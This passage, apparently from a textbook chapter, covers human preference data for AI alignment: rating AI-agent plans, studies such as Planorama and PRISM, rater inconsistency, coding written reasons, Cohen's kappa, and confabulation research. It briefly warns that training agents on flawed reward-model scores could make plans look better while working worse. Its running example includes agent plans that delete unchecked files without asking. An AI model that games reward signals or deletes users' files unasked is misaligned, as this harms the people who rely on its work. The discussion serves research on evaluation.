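Developers can avoid much of the guesswork by letting people try the result. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* with Arena Webdev Preferences, a collection of 6,858 choices between websites built by AI agents. Users described the website they wanted, received versions from two unnamed models, and voted for one. The researchers removed ties and kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites.

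These users judged finished websites, so their votes reflect whether a button worked, which a plan couldn't have shown them. AI judges also seem to benefit from seeing a website in use. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the users' choices from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot, and 69.1% with a record of another AI system using the websites. The extra information made no significant difference for GPT-5.6 Luna.

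Chi and colleagues didn't ask the same users to choose between plans first, so we can't tell from their data how often a few minutes of use changes someone's mind. Trying the result is also less practical for the server plans, because nobody can undo Plan B once it has run on the only copy of the files.

### Planorama and the plans that help

A direct test of whether people can pick the better plan requires both their choices and a record of what happens when someone follows each plan. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) collected both in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using an interface called Planorama. People carried out plans written by language models.

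The researchers took 150 maths questions and 150 trivia questions that needed several steps, and had language models write two plans for each. Each plan listed what people should work out at each step, without giving any answers. For the question "Where was the first tsar born?", the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

Users saw a question with its two plans in random order and chose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the plans at random, regardless of their choice, and revealed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for maths, web search for trivia, and three minutes per question. The 126 users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

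To decide which plan had helped more, Balepur and colleagues couldn't simply compare average results, because one plan might have gone to stronger users by chance. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of tasks together. Its basic formula resembles Bradley-Terry:

P(correct on the first try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × (skill − difficulty)))

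Here d measures how sharply a task separates stronger users from weaker ones. The full model also used how long correct answers took. Since both plans were for the same question, the plan with lower difficulty was the more helpful one.

The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions. Tossing a coin would get 50% on average. Several automatic ways of picking a plan did little better:

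| Way of picking a plan | Picked the more helpful plan, maths | Picked the more helpful plan, trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

With 150 questions per subject, random picks would usually score between 42% and 58%, so the users' results are compatible with either guessing or a modest ability to choose well. Part of the gap may come from the measure of helpfulness, since only eight or nine people on average carried out each plan. When two plans were about equally good, chance may have decided which came out ahead, and even a perfect forecaster would have missed some of these cases. The researchers got similar results when they replaced their statistical model with simple averages, but this doesn't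 remove the problem because the averages come from the same few people.

Planorama assigned plans at random, so some users received the plan they had chosen and others the plan they had rejected. Their accuracy and speed were mostly about the same either way. One person might work better with short plans and another with detailed ones, so each user could have known what suited them even if the majority was wrong. In that case, though, those who received their chosen plan should have done better.

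Balepur and colleagues then looked for features that predicted people's preferences. Users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. They also favoured trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because it looked orderly. Together, the measured features explained about 12% of the variation in users' preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. The same features explained almost none of the variation in helpfulness for maths plans and about 5% for trivia plans, where shorter plans did help.

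These are correlations, and they leave most of the variation in users' preferences unexplained. AI judges relied more on such features, which explained 37% of the variation in their preferences for maths and 58% for trivia. Unlike users, AI judges tended to favour trivia plans with more steps. Replacing raters with AI judges might therefore change the bias without reducing it.

The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some of the problems were nearly impossible to foresee. One preferred plan used a single search to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. It looked efficient, but when a user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rejected plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded.

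In other cases, users seem to have gone by familiarity. In one question, a basketball player had scored 345 points in 15 games, averaging 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game, and users had to work out how many three-pointers she averaged. Most users preferred a plan that used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other plan divided first: 345 / 15 = 23 points per game, and subtracting 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Only 30% of the people who followed the popular plan got the answer on their first try, compared with 100% for the other plan.

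These cases show why it is hard to tell whether a rater used the wrong standard or forecast badly. Balepur and colleagues told users to choose the plan that would help them most. A user who picked the orderly plan may have ignored that instruction, or may have followed it and believed that orderly plans are easier to use. Developers need to know which happened, because clearer instructions would help only if the user ignored the original ones. A user who forecast badly needs experience carrying out plans.

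In Planorama, unlike in the server case, people carried out the plans themselves. Many failures came from people making mistakes on a correct step. One user, for example, counted six letters in "Jessica". An AI agent makes different mistakes, so the GPT-4o agent's results are more relevant here. The plan that users preferred was the one that worked better for the agent 55.3% of the time in maths and 49.0% in trivia. But the users were predicting what would help themselves rather than the agent, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

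The reward models did worse than chance on this measure, giving the higher score to the plan that was better for the agent only 35% to 43% of the time. Training an agent on such scores could make its plans less effective even while making them look better.

All of Planorama's questions had a correct answer, and users could tell within three minutes whether a plan had worked. Raters of the server plans never find out whether the plan they chose would have worked. They may know more about files than Planorama's users knew about the Auckland Aces, but they have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

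### Whether there is a preference to measure

Even a rater who understands the plans and the goal may have no view on which plan is better. Survey researchers call an answer from someone without an opinion a *non-attitude*. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They may have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

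Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers often treat such answers as human values. They distinguish non-attitudes from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A rater who has never thought about old files may choose Plan A because they noticed the word "deletes" in Plan B. That choice is some evidence of what the rater cares about, but different wording might have reversed it. Answers can also be wrong because the rater misread the task.

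The researchers propose several checks for telling these cases apart. Applied to the server plans, they might look like this:

| Check | What the developers do | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Show the same pair again a week later | The rater had no real opinion |
| Wording | Replace "untouched for two years" with "not opened since 2024" | The rater formed a preference from the wording |
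| Order | Swap the left and right plans | The rater chose by position or without much thought |
| Related items | Show other plans that delete without asking | The rater has no stable view on deletion |

Asking raters the same question twice can show how much guessing affects a vote. Suppose the developers repeat the question for which 15 of the 20 raters preferred A to B, and 4 of the 20 switch sides. If raters with an opinion never switch and guessers pick either plan with equal probability each time, about half of the guessers should switch, so there are about 8 guessers. About 4 of them would have voted for A the first time. The other 12 raters would then have split 11 to 1 for A, which is 92% support instead of 75%. In Bradley-Terry terms, A's lead over B would grow from 1.10 to 2.40.

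A real rater with an opinion may change it after thinking about the plans for a week. The repeated pair also has to appear in the opposite order, or a rater who always picks the left-hand plan will look perfectly consistent.

None of these checks can show whether raters understand the question the same way. One rater may take "safer" to mean that mistakes are unlikely, and another that mistakes are easy to undo. Even if each gives the same answer every time, a developer who adds up their votes is combining answers to two different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or comparing answer patterns between groups to find such differences.

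Their evidence comes from two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chat replies, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer a request. The same person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart in 20% of the pairs the researchers examined from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but many more pairs gives 55%.

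They then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given different scores to an identical exchange, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by any value the rater might hold. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could reasonably find that answer either balanced or evasive.

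The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the exchange.

The wording of requests affected their harm scores in PluriHarms. One rater gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%. Those figures come from only three pairs of requests, which one researcher judged to be equivalent.

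It is unclear how far this applies to choices between plans. People use rating scales inconsistently, so a rater might score a reply at 87 one day and 54 the next, yet prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task, and that many such judgements probably reflect stable preferences. The server plans are a mixed case, since nearly everyone would reject a plan that wipes the server, but few people have a ready opinion on how many hours of delay a recoverable backup is worth.

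### Whether filtering removes noise or minority views

Researchers could remove raters who seem to have no real preference, but whether this improves the results depends on who those raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms.

The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater:

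inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for random groups of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers take a high ratio as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But requests within a theme can differ greatly. One person may ask which household items people misuse for self-injury so they can keep them out of reach, and another may ask how to hurt themselves. A careful rater who scores the first request at 5 and the second at 95 has high variance within the theme. A careless rater who scores both at 90 as soon as they see the topic has low variance, and so can look more reliable by this measure.

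Filtering also raised the average harm score, because the more consistent half of the raters scored about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise that averages out. This doesn't rule out random answering, which can shift the average on a scale with fixed ends. If attentive raters average 75, people who answer at random will average about 50 and pull the mean down without holding any permissive view. The averages alone can't show whether this happened or whether the less consistent raters objected to dangerous requests but saw little harm in the rest, which would produce the same difference.

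The 18.6% figure may overstate how often removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict. The simulation behind it repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict. It split raters at the median for consistency, so it left out half of them and not just a few extreme cases. Compared with using all raters, keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% fits the 17 prompts alone if there were about 91 in total, or both counts together if there were about 150. In the second case, removing the inconsistent raters would have changed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

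Some changes would also occur if the developers dropped half the raters at random, because a few votes can decide a close case, so a fair test would compare the filter with random removal. The less consistent half agreed with the full group more often than the more consistent half did, so the filter didn't simply reveal what most raters already thought.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and other measured traits predicted almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency. This makes it less likely that the filter removes a particular demographic group. It doesn't show that the filter keeps minority opinions, since people can share an opinion about AI without sharing an age or a political party. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

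Showing raters the same items twice would separate noise from minority views better than comparing their ratings of different requests within a theme. A rater who gives a request 10 and then 90 is probably contributing noise, while one who gives it 10 both times has a stable view, even if everyone else says 90. Developers could give less weight to the first rater's scores and keep the second's.

The developers would have to avoid treating disagreement with the majority as a sign of poor quality. In the invented vote on the server plans, the five raters who hated delay all ranked A last. They would pass a repeat test, but a filter based on agreement with the majority might remove them. Plan A's lead over B would then go from 15–5 to 15–0, and the developers could report that their raters unanimously preferred A.

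## Collecting and coding written reasons

The five raters who hate delay would be harder to dismiss if the developers could read why those raters ranked Plan A last, so the developers add a question about reasons to the rating page. They have to decide whether raters write freely or tick boxes, whether raters answer before or after choosing, how many reasons they can give, and whether they can skip the question.

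### Ways of asking

Tick-boxes are quick to fill in and easy to count. If the options are "safer", "faster" and "frees more space", the developers can have totals the same day. But a rater who rejected Plan A because the owner is away until Monday has no box to tick, and the list can suggest safety to a rater who hadn't thought about it. A text box lets raters give reasons that aren't on a list, and it doesn't suggest any. However, it takes longer to fill in, favours people who write easily, and produces answers that somebody has to read.

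Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used both formats with people who had just talked to chatbots. Participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written" on a slider from "very unimportant" to "very important", and also rated how well the chosen reply had done on the same qualities. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly for everything except safety, and both were mostly near the top of the scale. So people who thought a reply was well written tended to say they had chosen it for that reason. Some surely had, but anyone can agree with every compliment to the option they picked. Such answers show what raters think of the chosen reply, but not what decided the choice.

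The raters for *PrivacyAlign* first tick whether each response "Leaks Sensitive Information" or "Misses Relevant Information", then state a preference and explain it in a text box. This gives the developers ticks to count as well as explanations to read. But raters have just considered leaks and omissions when they start writing, so they probably mention them more often than they otherwise would.

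Asking raters for one reason makes the answers easy to count, but a rater who chose Plan A equally for making a backup and for asking the owner a question has to leave one out. If raters can give several reasons, some will add ones that didn't affect their choice. A compromise is to let them list every reason and then mark what mattered most.

A length limit also restricts how many reasons raters give. Written reasons averaged 483 characters in an earlier NVIDIA dataset and 215 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which limited raters to one or two sentences. The share that contained a keyword for correctness fell from 67.7% to 49.4%, and the shares for the other categories fell too. The developers attribute the drop to the shorter texts, so it doesn't mean that the second group of raters cared less about correctness.

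If giving reasons is optional, only raters who feel like writing will do it. In Kirk and colleagues' opening survey, 332 of the 1,500 participants used a free-text box for other things they wanted from an AI system, and there is no reason to think they were typical. Making reasons compulsory gets an answer from every rater, including those with nothing to report. Developers can also require reasons for only some judgements, which saves money and reduces the raters' work.

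Asking raters for their reasons before they choose makes them look harder at the plans, and some may notice only then that Plan B deletes files nobody has checked. But asking first can also change which plan they choose.

### When asking for reasons changes the choice

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered unrelated questions. Afterwards, everyone rated the jams. The control group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with only 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons. A second experiment, on choosing college courses, found a similar effect.

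Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for jam, since students can reasonably like a jam that experts rate poorly. A later paper, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), avoided this problem by asking students whether they were happy with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home from a set of well-known paintings and humorous posters. In the control group, 95% chose a painting, compared with 64% of those who had first thought about their reasons. Three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group.

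The researchers think this happens because people asked for reasons look for features that are easy to put into words, and then judge by those features. It is easier to say what is funny about a cartoon than what is good about a painting. Later work suggests the effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements but better at a more analytical task.

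None of these experiments involved AI, and it isn't obvious which way the effect would go for action plans. Comparing plans is partly analytical, so writing might help a rater spot a missing backup. But it is easier to write "it asks first" than to explain a vague sense that a forty-step plan is too fussy, even if the rater is right.

Asking raters for reasons after they choose keeps the request from influencing their choice, at least for the first pair. By the tenth pair, raters expect the question and may start to pick whichever plan is easier to defend. Developers can check for this by asking only a random half of their raters for reasons. If each half has about 200 people, and 75% of those asked prefer Plan A compared with 55% of the others, asking for reasons probably changed some choices. With 20 people in each half, chance could easily produce the same gap.

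### Three datasets with written reasons

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, the largest of the three datasets below. All three contain judgements of chat replies, not plans.

| Dataset | Size | What raters saw | How they gave reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people | Four replies at a time | Free text about the choice, for 44% of comparisons |
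| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs, each judged by three to five people | Two replies | 10 to 50 words about every choice |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people | Up to four replies at first, then two at a time | Sliders about the first choice, then free text about the whole conversation |

The 44% for Community Alignment is the share of all comparisons that have a reason, while the 28% mentioned earlier is the share of main-phase judgements for which raters had to write one.

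One Community Alignment rater wrote, "I preferred Response D for its measured advice", and praised the reply for recognising that children develop at their own pace. This explanation is useful for training because it is specific and concerns a single choice. But the rater was choosing among four replies, and the explanation doesn't show which of the other three lacked measured advice.

PRISM asked participants at the end of the conversation to describe an ideal interaction and say what was good or bad, what was missing and what they would change. Their free-text answers averaged 29 words. Participants gave reasons, but also complaints and wishes, such as that the chatbot should have asked them questions. Researchers who want to know why they preferred one reply have to separate the reasons from these other remarks.

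The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines are the strictest. Raters must state in the first sentence which response is better and by how much, and must avoid vague statements, lists and the first person. Banning "I think that..." makes the sentences more uniform, but it also turns them into claims about the responses. A rater who just liked the look of one response can't say so under these rules, and will probably write something about its clarity instead.

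The guidelines also ranked the criteria, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters were normally to consider length only when two replies tied on everything else, and then to lean towards the shorter one. A rater who writes "more concise" in such a case may be giving a faithful reason, but it reflects the rule rather than a preference for short replies.

This makes results like those of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) hard to interpret. Its developers had a language model sort raters' reasons for choosing between chat replies. Of these reasons, 90.1% mentioned factors close to those in the guidelines, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned things like agreement with the user's views. Earlier research had found that style and agreement with the user substantially influence people's judgements. The developers take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept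 raters focused on substance. But as with the raters of computer code, the guidance may have changed only what the raters wrote.

### From sentences to counts

Suppose the developers have 500 written reasons about the server plans. To count how often each kind of reason appears, they need a *coding scheme*, which is a fixed set of categories with rules for applying them.

Researchers begin by reading a sample, perhaps 100 reasons, and noting what raters bring up. They then group similar notes into categories such as safety, speed, space freed and trust in the agent. Some researchers use an existing list of categories instead. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, combined the two approaches to code 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI system should behave. The participants were stating wishes rather than explaining a choice, but the method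 is the same. One researcher read all the descriptions and gave 400 of them provisional labels. The pair then adopted an existing list of human values, redefined three of its categories and added two, one of which was for AI that behaves like a human.

The next step is to set rules for what counts as a mention of each category. For example, "A keeps a copy" counts as safety even though the word "safe" doesn't appear, while "It's safe to say that A is slower" doesn't count. The scheme also has to record whether each mention is favourable, mixed or unfavourable, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded as 1, 0 and −1. Of the 282 people in their data who mentioned AI that tries to influence its users, 265 were against it, so a plain count of mentions would have made it look like one of the most popular wishes.

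Two people code the same reasons independently, ideally without knowing which plan each rater chose. They should measure their agreement before they discuss the cases where they differ, since the discussion will bring their answers closer together. A third person decides any cases they can't resolve. If many disagreements involve one category, the coders rewrite its rule and code those reasons again.

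After coding the reasons, researchers must decide how to count them. If one rater wrote 40 of the 500 reasons, counting every reason gives that person 40 votes on what raters care about. Counting each rater at most once per category avoids this.

### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will agree on some reasons by luck, so the percentage on which they agree flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

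kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each mark the same 100 reasons as "safety" or not. They both say yes to 40 and both say no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, and each coder says yes to 10 of those. Observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.8.

Each coder said yes to 50 reasons. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said yes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both said no another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders' agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

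The same 80% agreement can be much less impressive for a rare category. Suppose they both say yes to 5 reasons, both say no to 75, and again disagree on 20, with each saying yes to 10 of those, so that each says yes to 15 in total. Two people who each say yes to a random 15% of reasons would agree 74.5% of the time, mostly on no, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person code 10% of their answers, and the average kappa across categories was 0.49, which they describe as moderate. Much of the disagreement arose because the two coders had consistent but different interpretations of certain categories, including one that combined helpfulness, friendship and love. They suggest that coders should develop the scheme together and discuss it. Even when coders agree, a broad category can hide differences between answers. Truthfulness was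 the most common wish, at 49%, but some of these people wanted cited sources, others wanted expert consensus, and a few wanted unpopular views that experts might reject.

Kappa also depends on which data the researchers removed before calculating it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements was 0.89 for raters' choices. The developers calculated this after keeping only the three closest answers for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those differed widely.

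### Coding by computer

Hand coding is too slow to cover every reason in Community Alignment. The quickest substitute is to count keywords, as HelpSteer3-Preference does. The paper notes that this misses many reasons because its list contains only common words. Keyword counts also combine opposite preferences. "Concise" and "detailed" both count towards the paper's length category, so the 31.2% of reasons in that category include praise for both short and long replies.

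A topic model groups texts by finding words that tend to occur together, without categories set in advance. Kirk and colleagues used a related method on the opening messages of PRISM conversations. Software turned each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings lay close together. It then found 22 clusters, which a language model named, and left 30% of the messages outside any cluster.

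Such methods give a quick overview and can reveal unexpected themes. They are less suited to analysing reasons, because they group texts by subject. "A asks first, so nothing gets lost" and "A asks first, which wastes a day" may well end up in the same cluster, although one rater is praising the plan and the other is criticising it.

Language models can follow a written rule and usually identify whether a sentence is for or against something, but they seem to be worse at creating the rules. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale let a model build its own categories as it read, the categories were useful at first but became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew, and the model rarely corrected them. The researchers then gave a model their own scheme. Nine of the model's ten most frequent categories were also in the human coder's top ten, but the model applied categories more freely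 than the human did, so its counts were higher.

Developers check a model's coding of reasons against coding done by people. Suppose a model labels 2,000 of 5,000 reasons as "safety", and the developers code a random 200 of the 5,000 by hand. In that sample, the model labelled 80 reasons "safety" and the developers labelled 60, with 54 in common. The model found 90% of the real cases (54 of 60), but only about two thirds of its "safety" labels were right (54 of 80). Because the developers labelled 60 of the 200 reasons "safety", the best estimate for the whole set is 30%, or 1,500 reasons, instead of 2,000.

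The check depends on the quality of the human coding. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample, kappa between human and model was 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.49 between the two human coders. The model may code about as well as a person, but the 0.55 may also be inflated because the main coder had seen the model's labels before her full pass through the answers. She noticed afterwards that they had made her more alert to one category, obedience.

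Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between AI advisors and explain their preference. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a scheme of 14 categories from 95 explanations, then applied it alongside Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Agreement was 0.96 on a version of kappa for three coders. This shows that the models applied the rules in the same way, but not that a careful person would have used those labels. The agreement is also less surprising because one of the models wrote the rules and another comes from the same company.

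The scheme also had a flaw that could not show up in a kappa score. The study set out to separate agreeing with an advisor's decision from agreeing with its reasons, but the most common category, "aligns with my views", combined the two. It covered explanations that the advisor matched the person's "thinking, values, or choices".

### Telling one reason from another

Park and colleagues' preparations for the study show how hard that separation can be for readers. They had a language model write advice on everyday dilemmas, with two different reasons for each recommendation. In one dilemma, someone is torn between a close friend's 30th birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One piece of advice is to go to the party because the friend is anxious and has always been supportive, while another recommends going because handling both commitments builds a reputation for composure and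 reliability.

The researchers recruited 42 people to check these texts. When participants saw one piece of advice and two values, they picked the intended value about nine times in ten. They also compared pieces of advice that made the same recommendation, and rated how different the reasons were from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different). The average rating was 3.02, and only 24% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

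GPT-4.1-mini had already rated the same kind of pairs on a similar scale, and the researchers had kept only dilemmas whose pairs it scored at least 4. So the model found a clear difference where people often did not. A model used to code raters' reasons could likewise split them into categories that human readers would hardly tell apart.

A model wrote each of these texts as advice expressing a single value. Raters' own reasons are shorter and messier, so they may be harder to tell apart. The contrast between the two tasks also suggests that coders see differences more easily when they are given categories. Two coders given the labels "care for others" and "personal success" may agree on nearly every reason, even though neither would have noticed the difference unprompted.

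### Why raters disagree

Coding reasons one at a time shows what raters mention, but understanding why they disagree about a pair of options requires looking at the disagreement as a whole. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements about chat replies this way and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors.

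Any of the four could make raters disagree about the server plans. The request is underspecified if, as in the earlier example, it doesn't mention that staff still need the old files. Two raters who understand the task the same way may disagree about whether a long, detailed plan is reassuring or tiresome. If one agent declined to delete anything, some raters would call it prudent and others useless. A rater may also have misread Plan B.

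Only the last of these is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in their data did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise, and that standard reward models, including those based on Bradley-Terry, failed to distinguish replies that everyone preferred from replies that only a majority preferred.

Written reasons help here mainly when several people explain their answers to the same question. "C, because staff need the files" looks odd alone but makes sense beside "A, because nobody opens them any more". Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so readers can compare reasons this way, although only some of the judgements include them.

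### What the coders cannot see

Two coders may assign all 500 reasons to the same categories, for a kappa of 1, even if 60 of the raters who wrote "A is safer" in fact picked Plan A because it was on the left. Both coders would be right to put those 60 reasons under safety. If the developers asked those raters whether "safer" meant a lower risk of losing files, the raters would sincerely say yes. That would confirm the label, but the developers would still be wrong about why the raters chose Plan A.

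## Whether people know why they chose

The 60 raters who picked Plan A for its position weren't lying when they wrote "A is safer". Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued that people make this kind of mistake regularly. Applied to raters, the argument runs:

1. People often have no access to what caused their choice.
2. When someone asks why they chose, they infer a plausible cause.
3. The inference feels to them like a report of what happened.

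If people sometimes lack access to the causes of their choices, a rater can sincerely give a reason that isn't why they chose. Most stated reasons may still be accurate. How far developers should discount them depends on how often people lack this access, and to which causes. The evidence below comes from choices between things like stockings, faces and political statements, not action plans.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

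The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

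Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying to test whether smell affects how people judge clothes. They aren't sure why it occurs. Shoppers may hold off on choosing the first things they see, in which case the cause is the order in which they looked. Someone who denied choosing by position could then be right, but still not know that the order had influenced them.

The result also doesn't show that everyone who chose the rightmost pair gave a false reason, since some of them might have chosen it wherever it lay. Suppose 100 raters see Plan A on the left and 70 choose it, while another 100 see it on the right and 50 choose it. If position only makes raters favour the plan on the left, about 50 of the first 70 would have chosen A on either side, and about 20 chose it only because it was on the left. If all 70 write "A is safer", the developers know that about 20 of them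 left out the deciding effect of position, but can't tell which raters those were.

Safety may have mattered even to those 20, who might never have picked a plan that wipes the server, whichever side it was on. Nisbett and Wilson likewise accept that participants in their own experiments may often have been right that something else influenced them more than the factor under test. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

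Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three people who choose the rightmost stockings and say they were the brightest:

- Sylvia believes that this pair is the brightest and chooses it for that reason. Her stated reason is faithful, although her belief is false.
- Roberto chooses by position without knowing it, and confabulates.
- Swati also chooses by position, but she hears "Why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice, so she gives a reason that would generally be a good one.

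Bortolotti thinks most participants were like Roberto, but doesn't rule out that some were like Sylvia or Swati. Developers would need to respond differently to each. A clearer question might get a better answer from Swati, but it wouldn't help Roberto, who doesn't know the answer. Sylvia has already answered correctly, but developers would still have a problem because the position of the stockings may have affected how they looked to her.

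### Where the reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people can't observe what caused a choice, they explain it by judging which causes would be plausible, using ideas they share with the people around them. For example, someone asked why they enjoyed a party may think about why people generally enjoy parties and answer that they liked the guests.

In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named things in various categories. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, students said things like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the pairs, although nearly all could remember them.

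People also name causes that had no effect. Another 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, and this made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

The most direct test is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a job applicant's file and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including her grades, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and asked the women how each had influenced their judgements. They also asked people who hadn't read a file how such details would influence their judgements. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is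 no relationship.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what should count, but outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgements, participants' reports were largely unrelated to the real effects but resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories. They argue that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

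Each of these correlations is based on only five details, so the low ones could easily be due to chance. An early reply to Nisbett and Wilson also objected to the statistical tests used in some of their studies. Its reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

Participants may agree with outsiders even when they aren't guessing. Someone who remembers being impressed by the applicant's grades will give the same answer as an outsider who assumes that grades matter. The comparison is still useful to developers, though. If people who never saw the server plans can predict what raters will write about them, developers learn little from the written reasons that they couldn't have guessed.

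These experiments can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and that many they expected to be harmless did matter.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then showed the chosen photograph again and asked people to explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to show the rejected photograph instead. People reported the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, so their explanations couldn't be faithful accounts of the choice.

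People show *choice blindness* when they fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. Hall and colleagues (2012) tested for it in moral attitudes and reported that people could reverse their attitudes moments after stating them. Researchers have since tested for it in people who judge AI outputs.

Choice blindness experiments show that people can readily give reasons that played no part in their choice. They don't show that people do this when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and colleagues suggest that they do, because they found no significant difference in content between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices. But explanations with the same content can have different sources. A participant who says "She has a nice smile" in two trials could be remembering a reason in one and inventing it in the other.

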